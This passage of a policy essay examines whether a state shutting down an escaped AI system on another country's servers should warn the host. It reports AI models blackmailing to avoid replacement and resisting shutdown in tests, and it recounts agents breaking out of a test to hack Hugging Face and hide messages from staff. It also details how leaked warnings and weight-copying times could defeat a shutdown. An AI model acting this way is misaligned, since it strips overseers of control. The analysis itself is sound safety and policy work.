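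Before acting, the coastal state must consult the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. It must also tell the people and companies whose interests it expects to affect, such as the ship's owner, and consider their views. It may consult independent experts from a list that the IMO maintains. In "cases of extreme urgency" it can skip these steps, but it must then notify everyone concerned without delay.

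The coastal state may act even if the flag state objects, but its action must be proportionate to the threatened damage. Proportionality depends on how probable that damage is, how likely the action is to work, and how much harm the action would cause. If the two states cannot settle a dispute by negotiation, either can demand conciliation and then arbitration.

Late notice alone seems to carry little penalty. The convention's compensation article covers only damage from measures that went beyond what was reasonably necessary. A state that wrongly skipped the consultation but otherwise stayed within that limit would apparently owe nothing under the article, although the convention leaves other legal remedies open.

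Some of these rules would suit the AI case. C could act at once if it had to, B would learn of the action promptly, and an outsider could later decide whether C had exaggerated the danger. A standing list of experts would also help, because B might trust an engineer it had already approved more than one that C chose during the emergency.

But the convention applies on the high seas, which belong to no state, while a data center is on B's territory. It also excludes warships and other ships on noncommercial government service, so it would be no guide to handling a system that B's own ministry runs. And the duty to tell the owner would be dangerous here because the owner could copy the AI system and send the copy abroad, which a tanker's owner cannot do with oil.

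The convention does not define extreme urgency either. Some shipwrecks leave days for discussion, but with an AI system that might copy itself within hours, C could claim extreme urgency and use the exception almost every time.

### Four hours of silence

The *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* covers terrorism at sea and ships that carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It took effect in July 2010, according to i-law's guide to maritime conventions. Article 8bis sets out what a state must do to board another country's ship on suspicion of one of these offenses.

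Normally, a state that wants to board a ship must ask the flag state to confirm the ship's nationality and then ask for permission to board. The flag state can agree, possibly with conditions. It can also search the ship itself, search it jointly with the requesting state, or refuse. Nobody may board without the flag state's express authorization.

Each country can loosen this rule in advance for its own ships. It can notify the IMO that another state may board and search a ship if the country has not answered within four hours of acknowledging a request to confirm the ship's nationality. Or it can authorize boarding in general, with no waiting period. It can withdraw either permission at any time. If a country has given neither permission, other states may not treat its silence as consent.

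A refusal therefore prevents the boarding only if it arrives within the four hours. A state that boards without following the procedure breaks the protocol and is liable for damage from unlawful measures. A state that follows the procedure can also be liable if its suspicion proves unfounded and the ship had done nothing to justify the search.

In its declaration under the protocol, Denmark says that such authorization means only that it will not complain of an infringement of its sovereignty, and that it cannot authorize another state to take legal action on its behalf. A promise this narrow might be the easiest for B to make about a data center, because B's ministers would not have to pretend that C's officials were acting for B or that B had endorsed C's evidence.

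Under the four-hour rule, C does not need to know whether B's delay is honest or deliberate, which addresses one of the worries about warning a host first. However, the four hours start only when the flag state acknowledges the request. Article 8bis requires it to do so immediately, but a government that wanted to stall could ignore the message, and a badly organized one could miss it, as Services Australia at first missed OpenAI's email.

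Four hours might also be long enough for an operator to copy a complete set of model weights. A ship under watch cannot get far in that time, although its crew might throw something overboard. The protocol covers only ships outside every country's territorial waters. Accepting searches there does not commit a government to accepting them in its own harbors, and it might be even more reluctant to allow one in a data center full of its citizens' files.

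### Ninety-six hours to object

Police in one European Union member state can often tap a phone being used in another without help from that state's authorities. Article 31 of *Directive 2014/41/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires them to tell the other state about the tap.

If the police know when they order the tap that the person is or will be abroad, they must give notice before it starts. If they find out later, they must give notice immediately, even if the tap is already over. The European Union's standard form therefore covers interception that "will be, is or has been carried out".

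The notified country can then object within 96 hours, but only if its own law would not have allowed the tap in a similar domestic case. It can order the other country to stop the tap or not to start it. It can also ban the use of material already collected, or set conditions on its use. Article 31 does not require the police to wait for an answer, so the tap can continue if the notified country does not reply.

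The best-known test of Article 31 is the case of EncroChat, a company that sold encrypted phones popular with criminals. In spring 2020 French police, working with the Dutch, used the company's server in France to install software on users' phones in many countries, including thousands in Germany. This resembles C's plan more closely than an ordinary phone tap does, because the French changed the software running on equipment in other countries without needing those countries' help. However, they were copying messages and wanted the phones to keep working.

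German police and prosecutors had heard about the plan at a video conference that March, but a Berlin court doubted that France had met its duty to notify Germany. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on April 30, 2024, that the operation counted as interception and that France therefore had to notify the country where each user was. If France could not tell which German authority was responsible, it could notify any it considered appropriate. The court also held that the duty protects users as well as the notified country.

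Under the ruling, a prosecution can still succeed if notice was late or missing. National courts mostly decide for themselves whether to admit the evidence, but they must disregard it if the defendant cannot effectively challenge it and it is likely to weigh heavily in the verdict. Germany's highest criminal court had already allowed EncroChat evidence in 2022. Losing evidence would matter much less to C than to a prosecutor, because C mainly wants the machines off.

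The case also provides some evidence that advance notice can stay secret. Officials in several countries knew beforehand, yet the operation ran for more than two months before EncroChat discovered it and told its users to throw away their phones. This evidence is limited, however, because those officials were police with a common target.

Even these close partners have struggled to apply the rule consistently. In June 2026, nine years after the directive came into use, the European Commission reported in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that member states still interpreted "interception of telecommunications" differently. The Commission wants to clarify the notice procedure and let countries carry out some measures provisionally where strictly necessary to keep them effective.

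| Rule | What the acting side must normally do | If notice is late or missing | If the other state refuses or does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 convention | Consult the flag state first, except in extreme urgency | Arbitrators can rule on the breach, but compensation covers only excessive measures | The coastal state may still act |
| 2005 protocol | Ask the flag state for permission | Boarding without permission breaks the protocol | A refusal prevents boarding; four hours of silence permits it if the flag state has agreed to this in advance |
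| EU directive | Notify the other country before, during or after the tap | The other country can still stop the tap and restrict the material; courts decide about evidence | An objection ends the tap; silence lets it continue |

A right to object works well for a phone tap because the tap goes on for weeks and the other country can end it. A shutdown is over in minutes, so by objecting B could decide only whether the machines restart. That might be acceptable if C started by cutting the machines' connections. B could agree in advance that C may do this without asking, as long as C tells B's duty officer as it starts. B could reconnect the machines if it found the claim false, and C would need B's express permission for anything irreversible.

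### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The planned US–China channel for AI incidents is much more modest. The White House announced it on September 25, 2026, after a summit in Washington, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two countries did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

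In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements had not yet specified the channel's staffing, its alert thresholds, or what either side should do after an alert.

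Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He did not mention the incident channel in the remarks reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and no later announcement seems to have settled the channel's thresholds or staffing.

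A government that agrees to report its own incidents has not agreed to let other governments respond to them. On Bessent's description, a channel of this kind would let country A, where the developer is based, tell B that its model had escaped and was probably running on B's servers. That would help C, because B would hear this from a government with little reason to invent it. But neither A nor C would gain any right to interfere with the servers.

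The channel also depends on how soon each government hears from its own companies. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By Chan's standard, the break-ins at C's banks might not qualify until the money had been stolen.

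Some domestic reporting rules already exist, but they are slow for this purpose, because a government that first hears about an escape after three days cannot give another government an early warning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a Californian deadline of 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a New York deadline of 72 hours for safety incidents. A voluntary EU code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

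### What AI proposals say about notice

Current AI proposals offer little guidance on whether to warn a host state before acting on its territory. The most explicit text comes from people who want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want a halt because they think building such a system with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe (MIRI's *Summary*, 2026). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit.

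*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest AI training runs and monitor the specialized chips they need. Inspectors would initially have continuing physical access to the chips. If the host state joined, it would already have agreed to let outsiders into its data centers, so a request to inspect particular machines would be much less of a shock.

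A related draft treaty appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's introduction, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, calls the text illustrative and says its writers are not well versed in international law. Article XII would let a member state use cyber operations, seizures or military force against a project to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, even in a country that had not joined. Except in emergencies, the member state would first have to try other approaches, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

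The article does not require the acting state to warn the host. The state would have to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, but only "at initiation or as soon as security permits", which means when the action begins or later. In slower cases, the host would already have learned from the sanctions that something worse might follow, though not when.

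Members would also promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation and not to retaliate. This goes further than the maritime treaties and directly addresses the danger that a state will misread the action. But a country outside the treaty has made no such promise and might well see the attack as an act of war. The article also seems to be written for deliberate projects, so it might not cover the system in country B, which nobody there is knowingly developing or deploying.

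A state might also try to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The threat works only if rivals know about it beforehand, but they need not know when or how the sabotage would happen. This general warning would not mean that the host had consented, and the host could still mistake a particular shutdown for the start of something larger.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) covers an earlier step, deciding whether an incident needs an international response at all. It sorts incidents into those that require international coordination, those that require only an alert, and those that other countries can ignore. Theft or escape of model weights and loss of the developer's control lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which countries must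 report even a single case of smallpox.

They tried their criteria on ten cases and judged that five called for coordination, two for an alert and three for neither. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The paper does not discuss giving notice before one state acts on another's territory. Its list of immediate triggers could still fill a gap in the US–China channel or in a memorandum like the one Smeets proposes, because B and C could agree in advance that an escaped model counts as an emergency. B and C would still need to agree on what proves that a model has escaped.

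Zhang and colleagues focus on prevention and monitoring. They recommend that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safety measures for dangerous capabilities. Their main recommendations do not include a rule on notifying another country before a shutdown.

### Refusal, abuse and forewarning

The governments most willing to give standing consent are probably those that would have helped anyway. A host allied with the operator would not sign, or would withdraw its consent when C called. An operator could also rent space in a country outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other country through pressure and incentives. But the two rivals would have to agree first. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, has said that the limited results of their September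 summit may be close to the most their relationship can bear.

Rival states might agree to act themselves even if they would not let another state act on their territory. B could promise to disconnect suspect machines within an hour of receiving a request in an agreed form, and to examine the evidence afterwards. Under the 2005 protocol, a flag state can similarly choose to search its own ship. C would still have to trust B to disconnect the machines without telling the operator, but B would not have to let a foreign government into its networks.

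C could also abuse standing permission by inventing an emergency. B could borrow protections from the older treaties, such as compensation for excessive measures and an outside arbitrator. It could also limit the permission to disconnecting named machines for a fixed time, and require C to hand over a record of every command it sent.

B's strongest protection would be the right to withdraw its consent at any moment, but then C could not rely on that consent in a crisis. If withdrawal took effect after thirty days, C would have more certainty, but B would have to put up with any abuse for a month. Small countries may also suspect that they will always be hosts and never acting states. The draft treaty addresses abuse through review by an Executive Council. If the council's first members were the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues propose, the countries most likely to use force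 would be reviewing their own actions.

Finally, the operator can learn what to expect from a published procedure, and so may the AI system if it can read the news. Under a four-hour rule, both could work out how much time they had once they learned of a request. Smeets suggests that allies could keep their framework classified, partly because they may not get it right the first time, and publish a separate version to show adversaries where the limits are. For data centers, they could disclose that consent exists but keep the lead times, contacts and standards of evidence secret.

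Secrecy has drawbacks here as well. B's parliament could not properly debate what its government had agreed to, and the hospital would not know to keep a backup in another building. Some rules could be made public and still reveal little of use. If C's first step is always to cut the connections without warning, an operator that has read the rule still does not know when the cut will come. It could prepare by keeping a spare copy in another country, but a cautious operator might do that even without a treaty.

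## What an operator or an AI system could do with a warning

A leaked warning defeats the shutdown in country B only if the news reaches the operator or the AI system, the recipient believes it, the recipient acts before the machines go off, and the action keeps the system running or lets someone restart it. If each of these four steps had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the warning would defeat the shutdown about one time in sixteen. But the steps are not independent, because an operator that already knows what it is hosting will believe a rumor quickly and may have planned how to save a copy.

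### How the news could travel

The warning can leak through routine inquiries, without anyone in B betraying a secret. Suppose C's foreign minister calls B's at noon about a shutdown at six. B's minister asks the cyber agency whether the claim is plausible. The agency has a list of internet addresses but doesn't know who uses them, so it asks the telecom regulator, which asks the cloud company that rents out the servers. Meanwhile, someone in the energy ministry, worried about the hospital, asks the electricity company what else the data center's supply line feeds. The electricity company phones the site manager to ask whether an interruption that evening would cause trouble, and he mentions the call in the staff chat.

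By then the message doesn't mention country C or an AI system, but it may still be enough to alert the operator. If a regulator asks about one customer and the electricity company asks about the power on the same afternoon, an operator with something to hide can guess what the message left out. B could make its questions less revealing by asking for the records of fifty customers instead of one, or by using records it already has.

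Permanent channels between governments have the same weakness. Paul Triolo told VOA that the planned US–China incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

The last step, in which the AI system reads the warning in the staff chat, is no longer far-fetched. Many companies give AI assistants access to their email, and a system that has broken into a network may not need permission. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also accessed its staff messaging platform, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI attributes the break-in to the agents' efforts to solve a test, so they had no obvious reason to look for news of a shutdown. But an agent with that access could have read such news if someone had posted it.

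A single agent that saw the warning could also have passed it on to the others. Since May, OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another on a shared internal server.

An operator's doubts about a warning protect C less than one might expect, because the operator can act on the warning without believing it. A data center company receives plenty of hoaxes and mistaken complaints, and an honest one may well ignore a vague rumor. But an operator that wants to save the system can copy it just in case, and if the rumor is false, it has lost a few hours of network capacity.

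### How long copying takes

Mistral (2026), a French AI company, lists its model Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. The model uses only 52 billion of them on a given piece of text, but a complete copy must include them all. At one byte per parameter, the file is 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second would take 14 minutes to send it.

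The table below gives the transfer time for three connection speeds and three ways of storing the numbers. These times are for a transfer that uses the whole connection and never stalls, so real transfers would usually take longer.

| Storage per parameter | File size | 10 gigabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2.1 terabytes | 28 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 47 hours |
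| 1 byte | 1.05 terabytes | 14 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 23 hours |
| Half a byte | 0.53 terabytes | 7 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 12 hours |

The middle speed is probably typical for a customer renting an ordinary server. Spheron, a cloud computing company, tells customers in a guide to expect the 675-gigabyte file of Mistral's previous large model to take one to two hours to download, which implies a speed of 0.75 to 1.5 gigabits a second. The operator may have much faster lines between its own sites.

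These figures give a rough value for *m*, the time the recipient of a leak needs to copy the weights. In the earlier example, a prior agreement let B check C's claim and act on it in three hours. If copying takes 2 hours 20 minutes, three hours' notice is safe only if the leak takes more than 40 minutes to arrive. If copying takes 14 minutes, the leak must take more than 2 hours 46 minutes. B's officials therefore have to keep the secret for longer if the data center has a faster connection.

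### What changes the copying time

A model stored in a coarser number format takes up less space. Mistral offered its previous large model in versions that correspond to all three rows of the table. An operator in a hurry would probably take the smallest version it already had, since converting a large model also takes time.

Limits on outgoing traffic could matter far more. In 2025 Anthropic described what it called preliminary controls on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. Because the weights are so large, sending them over a slow connection would take a long time, which gives the company a better chance to notice and block a theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a 1.05-terabyte file would take 105 days to send.

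Compression weakens this protection. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that heavy compression could cut the time needed to get weights out under tight limits from months to days. C would still be much better off than if getting the weights out took only minutes.

The data center in B probably wouldn't have such limits. They suit a company that mostly sends its customers text, because text takes up little space and a terabyte leaving the building would stand out. It would stand out much less at a company that rents servers to all comers, since some of its customers send video and nightly backups. Even if the data center had limits that might hold back an AI system or an outside thief, the operator could lift them to save its customer's model.

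Encryption similarly makes a copy of the file useless to anyone without the key, and it does not make the file much slower to send. To run the model, however, the machines must decrypt the weights, so whoever controls those machines may be able to get the key or the decrypted numbers. If the developer in country A holds the only key and the machines must request it each time they start, the developer could refuse the next request. The system in the hypothetical escaped with its files in working order, so C cannot expect much help from encryption.

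If the operator already has a recent backup abroad, it has nothing left to copy, and C loses little if the warning leaks. Mistral Large 4 is an extreme case because Mistral publishes the weights for anyone to download. If a system built on that model escaped human control, the operator could download the model again after the shutdown. The warning would only help the operator save what the system had added, such as changes to the weights, notes about its task, or stolen passwords.

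### What a copy needs in order to run

A copy is useless without suitable computers. vLLM's setup guide *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists the hardware for Mistral's previous large model as eight Nvidia H200 AI chips for the one-byte version or four of Nvidia's newer B200 AI chips for the half-byte version. Mistral Large 4 is about one and a half times as large, so it would need correspondingly more memory.

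That is a serious obstacle for a private person with a copy on a disk, but not for a company that can rent the machines by the hour. An AI system would have to find someone willing to rent to it or break into suitable machines. It would also have to pay, or avoid paying, without attracting attention. The AI system in country B has already obtained servers once.

One rented machine can run far fewer copies of the system than a data center can. If the system was running thousands of copies of itself to attack C's banks, the operator might be able to restart only a few of them elsewhere. C would have failed to remove the system but could have slowed it a great deal. Whether the leak defeated the shutdown depends on what C was trying to achieve.

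### Moving a job that is already running

An operator may care more about the work in progress than about the weights. To move a running job, it needs the weights at the new site, enough free machines there, and a record of what the job was doing.

There seem to be no published measurements of how long it takes to move a large AI agent to another site in an emergency, so these times are rough estimates. If a second site already has the model loaded, the operator only has to send the record of the current task, which is mostly text and could take seconds or a few minutes to send. If the second site has the weights but no machines running them, starting the model might take several minutes to an hour. If it has neither, the operator must copy the weights and find and prepare machines, which could take a few hours to several days.

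Moving a training job to another site is much harder than moving a finished model. A large job may need thousands of chips working in step, and few sites have that many idle. The operator would more likely save the latest version of the weights, stop the job and look for another site later. A warning might therefore preserve the progress so far, but the shutdown would still interrupt the training.

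An honest company warned of an outage might do what Amazon did in the Gulf and move as much as it can, including an AI system it doesn't know is dangerous. If B identifies the customer running that system, the company can leave that customer's machines alone, but B will also have alerted anyone inside the company who might want to help the customer.

### Strengthening defenses

The quickest response to a warning is to lock C out. The operator can disconnect its management software from the internet within minutes of deciding to, even if it does not know how C got in. Repairing the flaw could take hours if the software's maker has already published a fix, and days or weeks if nobody yet knows what the flaw is. Posting guards at the doors, or asking a court to forbid the shutdown, would probably take hours to days.

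OpenAI's experience in July shows how quickly one operator responded to an attack, although the company was defending itself against its own agents. On July 5 it found that agents had taken over an internal server that they were supposed to use only for fetching software. It took the server offline that day and added new protections by the end of the next. In the first hours of July 20, after a later alert, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used to exchange messages.

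The protections of July 5 and 6 did not last. By July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet through a different flaw. This favors surprise, since a capable system might find another route within days of C closing one. But it also suggests that an operator can't be sure a hasty repair will keep C out.

Locking C out matters much less if B is willing to help C, because B's police can cut the power however well the operator protects its management software. But neither B's police nor C's hackers can reach a copy of the weights sent abroad, so C should worry mainly about copying and moving when B cooperates. If B sides with the operator, better defenses could be enough to defeat a remote shutdown.

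### A network whose operators fought back

In September 2024, the operators of Raptor Train, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), reacted while the American government was shutting it down. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, the network consisted of more than 200,000 consumer devices in the United States and elsewhere. Hackers backed by the Chinese government used it to disguise their attacks, and it had existed since May 2020, according to Lawfare.

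Under court orders, the FBI took over the servers that controlled the botnet and sent the devices commands to remove the malicious software. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in a speech quoted by TechTarget that when the operators realized what was happening, they tried to move the devices to new servers and flooded the FBI with traffic to disrupt its work. He said the FBI and its partners blocked that attack and found the new servers "in just a matter of hours", and that the operators then destroyed those servers and abandoned the botnet. A report carried by USAGM, the agency that oversees VOA, describes the move as an attempt to switch to a backup system.

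No public account suggests that anyone had warned the operators. They seem to have noticed the operation itself, which took long enough for them to respond. Even without telling anyone in B, C could face the same problem if it switched off machines one row at a time. Preparation also mattered, because an operator with a backup system can react much faster than one that has to build one.

The FBI succeeded anyway, but C might find it harder. To use the hijacked devices again, the operators had to connect them to the new servers, and those connections probably helped the FBI find the servers. A copy of an AI model on an unplugged disk makes no connections for C to trace. Wray also thought that the operators gave up because they realized whom they were facing. An operator in B that expects its government's protection may be harder to discourage. Most of this account comes from the agency that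 ran the takedown, so the pursuit may have been less smooth than it sounds.

### How AI systems have reacted to a coming shutdown

The evidence that an AI system might act on a warning comes mostly from artificial tests. In 2025 Anthropic gave models control of an email account at a fictional company, where they could read about plans to shut them down or replace them. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported that it tested 16 models and that models from every developer at least sometimes did harmful things, including blackmail, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

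Fortune (2025) gives blackmail rates for five of the models: 96 percent of runs for both Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. These rates come from one invented situation and don't measure how often the models would blackmail someone in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a text from that time in which Anthropic said it knew of no case outside testing.

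According to the Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward no longer resort to blackmail in this test, though the company still considers the wider problem unsolved. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other failures in leading models, such as sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A developer can evidently train a model to stop one bad behavior without making it reliable in general.

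In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks people have concluded too much from such tests. He accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that this does not show future models would resist when the result would be a catastrophe, because no test has involved one. He looks most closely at a study by Schlatter and colleagues, in which thirteen models worked on math problems and learned partway through that they were about to be shut down. By his account, three kept working in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut that rate to 2 percent or less in two of the three, but only to 72 percent in the third.

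Thorstad also cites researchers at Google DeepMind who found that three leading models stopped resisting once they were told exactly how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. Some of the resistance may therefore have been confusion about which instruction took priority. A system that finds a partial explanation of a shutdown in somebody's email might resist, although it would have complied with a clear order. C could not rely on a clear order in the hypothetical, because the system has already stopped obeying its developer.

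For the same reason, low rates in tests of ordinary models should not reassure C much. C would be dealing with the one system that escaped and broke into banks, which may be quite unlike the average model. But threatening an executive in an email is much easier than copying a terabyte abroad and finding machines to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* includes copying weights to outside servers among the behaviors that research has documented, but it also says that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist.

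An AI system could use a warning even if it didn't care about survival. OpenAI says it trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in to be highly persistent. An agent like that might treat a shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task.

### When the system has spread before anyone can warn

All of this assumes that C finds out about the system while it is still in one place. In the Hugging Face incident, the company that built the agents took more than a week to discover what they had done.

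OpenAI's agents reached the public internet on July 8, 2026, and broke into Hugging Face's computers between July 11 and 13. Once they could run commands on one machine there, they took control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI received an alert about odd activity on its own network on July 19, but did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20. It told the public the next day.

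The discovery also involved some luck. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and heard that they had already been canceled. OpenAI had found the credentials while investigating the alert, and Hugging Face had found them while investigating the attack.

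Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm and staff traced it to agents in a test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

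Twelve days passed between the agents first accessing the internet and OpenAI discovering it. In that time, a system could have sent out a file the size of Mistral Large 4 twelve times, even at 100 megabits a second. OpenAI's agents are not known to have copied their own weights. They ran on OpenAI's computers and controlled Hugging Face's from there, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down its own machines. Even so, the shutdown was slow. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down every job using that family of models, then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29.

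Country C would start with less information than OpenAI, which had its own logs and engineers. C might first notice the thefts from its banks, then need days to trace them to a data center in B and establish that an AI system was responsible. The system has also copied itself at least once, to get from the developer's computers in A to the servers in B, and it may have left other copies along the way.

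Records of outgoing traffic could help C judge whether it is too late. If the suspect machines have sent out much less data since they started than even a heavily compressed copy would need, a complete copy has probably not left through the network. If they have sent several terabytes, C should assume a complete copy has left. B's telecom companies are the most likely to have these records, so C may have to tell someone in B about the problem to learn how dangerous a leak would be. It could ask for the traffic totals of a whole group of data centers without mentioning a shutdown.

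If copies are already running in other countries, secrecy in B protects little, and B's help in tracing them matters more. If C cannot tell whether there are other copies, it has to consider that a leak would do the most harm if C has caught the system early, before it has spread. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, and its scale of warning levels starts with signs that appear only in research. A government that followed such signs might catch a system while it was still in one building, but it would have less proof to show the host.

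## What international law says about notice

Country C may owe country B a warning under international law even if C has good practical reasons to stay silent. No treaty deals specifically with one state disabling an escaped AI system on another's territory, so general rules would apply. What those rules require of C depends on how it justifies the shutdown.

Suppose that a private company runs the data center, that B's government has done nothing wrong, and that C expects the AI system to copy itself to other countries in six hours.

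### Whether C needs an excuse

C needs a legal excuse only if switching off the machines breaks a rule. States disagree about whether it always does, because they disagree about whether a remote operation can violate another state's sovereignty. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarizes a survey of the positions that NATO members had published by early 2026. Most agree with France that sovereignty is a rule that such an operation can break, while Britain, with some American support, disagrees.

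The gap is narrower in practice. Most of the allies would probably see a breach if an operation caused physical damage or injury on another state's territory, and no breach if its effects were negligible. They would judge anything in between case by case. Switching off some rented servers would fall in between, but would look much more like a breach if a hospital lost its records as a result.

Statements from 2025 show the same disagreement outside NATO. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand considers sovereignty fully applicable, so an operation can be unlawful even if it falls well short of force. New Zealand does not think sovereignty prohibits every unauthorized intrusion. It would allow necessary measures with "minimally destructive effects" against malicious cyber actors. If an AI system counts as such an actor, C could use New Zealand's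 view to argue that it needed no excuse and therefore had no legal duty to warn anyone. But B may share Thailand's view, so C's lawyers would still want to prepare an excuse.

### Consent

The simplest excuse is that B agreed. The International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 20, C does not wrong B if B validly consents to the shutdown and C stays within the limits of that consent.

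B can consent before the shutdown or while it is under way, so a call made as the first machine stops could still bring consent for the rest of the operation. If B approves only afterwards, it merely gives up its right to complain. C cannot presume consent, even if B is a close ally whose approval is predictable, because the Commission requires a state to have actually expressed its consent.

A secret call to one official may not be enough either. The official must have authority to consent for the state, and different acts may need different officials. The head of B's cyber agency may have no authority to let a foreign government shut down a company's machines. C should find out who has that authority before it calls, because B could later argue that C ought to have known the official lacked it.

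Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can also invalidate consent. B could say that it never properly agreed if C exaggerated its evidence, or if C gave it a deadline and threatened to act alone.

A state can sometimes consent through its conduct. In 1911 arbitrators decided that France had implicitly consented to the British arrest of Vinayak Savarkar, an Indian prisoner who had escaped from a ship at Marseille, because a French gendarme had helped with the arrest. If a duty officer in B kept the machines off at C's request, that might also imply B's consent. C would be unwise to count on that, since the Commission also wants consent to be clearly established.

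Six hours is enough time to get consent if C can reach the right minister. C would still risk the news leaking while the minister decides.

### Countermeasures against a host that has done nothing wrong

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but is permitted in response to another state's breach. C may take one only against the state responsible, and only to make it stop the breach or repair the damage. The Commission warns in the commentary reprinted in *Countermeasures* that a state taking countermeasures acts at its own risk. If C wrongly concludes that B broke the law, C may itself be responsible for a breach.

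Nobody controls the AI system that is breaking into C's banks, and it runs on machines that a private company rents out. Neither the system nor the company acts for B, so C would have to show that B itself breached a duty. The most likely one is due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. The International Court of Justice stated this duty in 1949, in a case about British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters.

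States disagree about whether the duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. Most NATO members think it does, according to ComplexDiscovery, but Britain and the United States do not think it is binding there yet. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a legal exercise from NATO's cyber defense research center in Estonia, lists Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada among the states that have described it as a voluntary norm. New Zealand has since updated its statement on due diligence, according to MFAT's *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025), so its place on that list may be out of date.

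Even if the duty is binding, B does not breach it by failing to stop something it did not know about, so C would have no right to take a countermeasure against B. If C tells B what is happening and B could stop it but does nothing, C may have the breach it needs to justify one.

Six hours is probably too short for C to show that B was negligent. There is no agreed deadline after which a slow response counts as negligence, and B could reasonably spend several hours checking such an unusual claim. C would have a stronger case if B had known about the break-ins for weeks and protected the operator. The case would be stronger still if one of B's ministries ran the system, because the break-ins might then count as B's own acts.

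C might instead blame country A, where the developer is based, for failing to control the company. If A had broken the law, C could take countermeasures against A. But that would not excuse C for breaching an obligation it owes to B.

### Article 52 and the bank account example

If B has broken the law, Article 52 requires C, before responding, to call on B to stop the breach and repair any damage. C must also notify B of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It can do all of this at about the same time. The Commission required notice because countermeasures can have serious consequences, so the other state should have a chance to reconsider.

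The notice requirement has an exception for "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights". The Commission gives the example of a state that breaks the law and keeps assets in the injured state's banks. If the injured state announces that it is about to freeze those assets, the other state can withdraw them within a very short time, so the injured state may freeze them without warning.

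This closely resembles C's problem, because model weights can leave a data center much as money can leave a bank. But the two cases differ in three ways, all of which weaken C's position.

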